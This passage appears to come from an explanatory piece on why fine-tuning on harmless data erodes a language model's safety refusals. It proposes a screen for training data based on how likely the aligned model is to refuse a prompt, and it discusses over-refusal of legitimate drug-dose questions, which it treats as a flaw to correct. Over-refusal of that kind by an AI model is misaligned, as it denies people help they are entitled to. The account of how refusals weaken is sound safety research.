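### Comparing the target answer with the model's own

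So a loss of safety after training on harmless data doesn't prove forgetting. To isolate forgetting, a researcher has to change the model without training it to replace refusals with answers. Adding random noise to the weights does this, as in Kim's experiment, and so does training on answers that the aligned model wrote itself.

A developer's screen therefore has to consider more than the text of each example. It would estimate how likely the aligned model is to refuse the prompt, then check whether the target answer complies. If refusal is likely and the target is helpful, the screen would flag the example as risky, even if a content filter found both the prompt and the answer harmless. The projection difference used in persona screening would suit this because it subtracts the model's own answer from the training answer. The developer would need a vector for compliance instead of one for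 sycophancy.

Such a screen should probably measure how likely the model is to refuse, not just whether it refused in one sampled answer. In the four matched datasets, harmfulness had already risen noticeably when the model refused only 18% of the prompts.

But these examples also correct over-refusal. A hospital may fine-tune a model because it refuses legitimate questions about drug doses, and the screen would flag the data the hospital most needs. Deleting that data would leave the model as unhelpful as before. It may be better to keep it and add refusals of harmful requests about drugs, so that the model learns to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones, although this kind of replay can bring over-refusal back.
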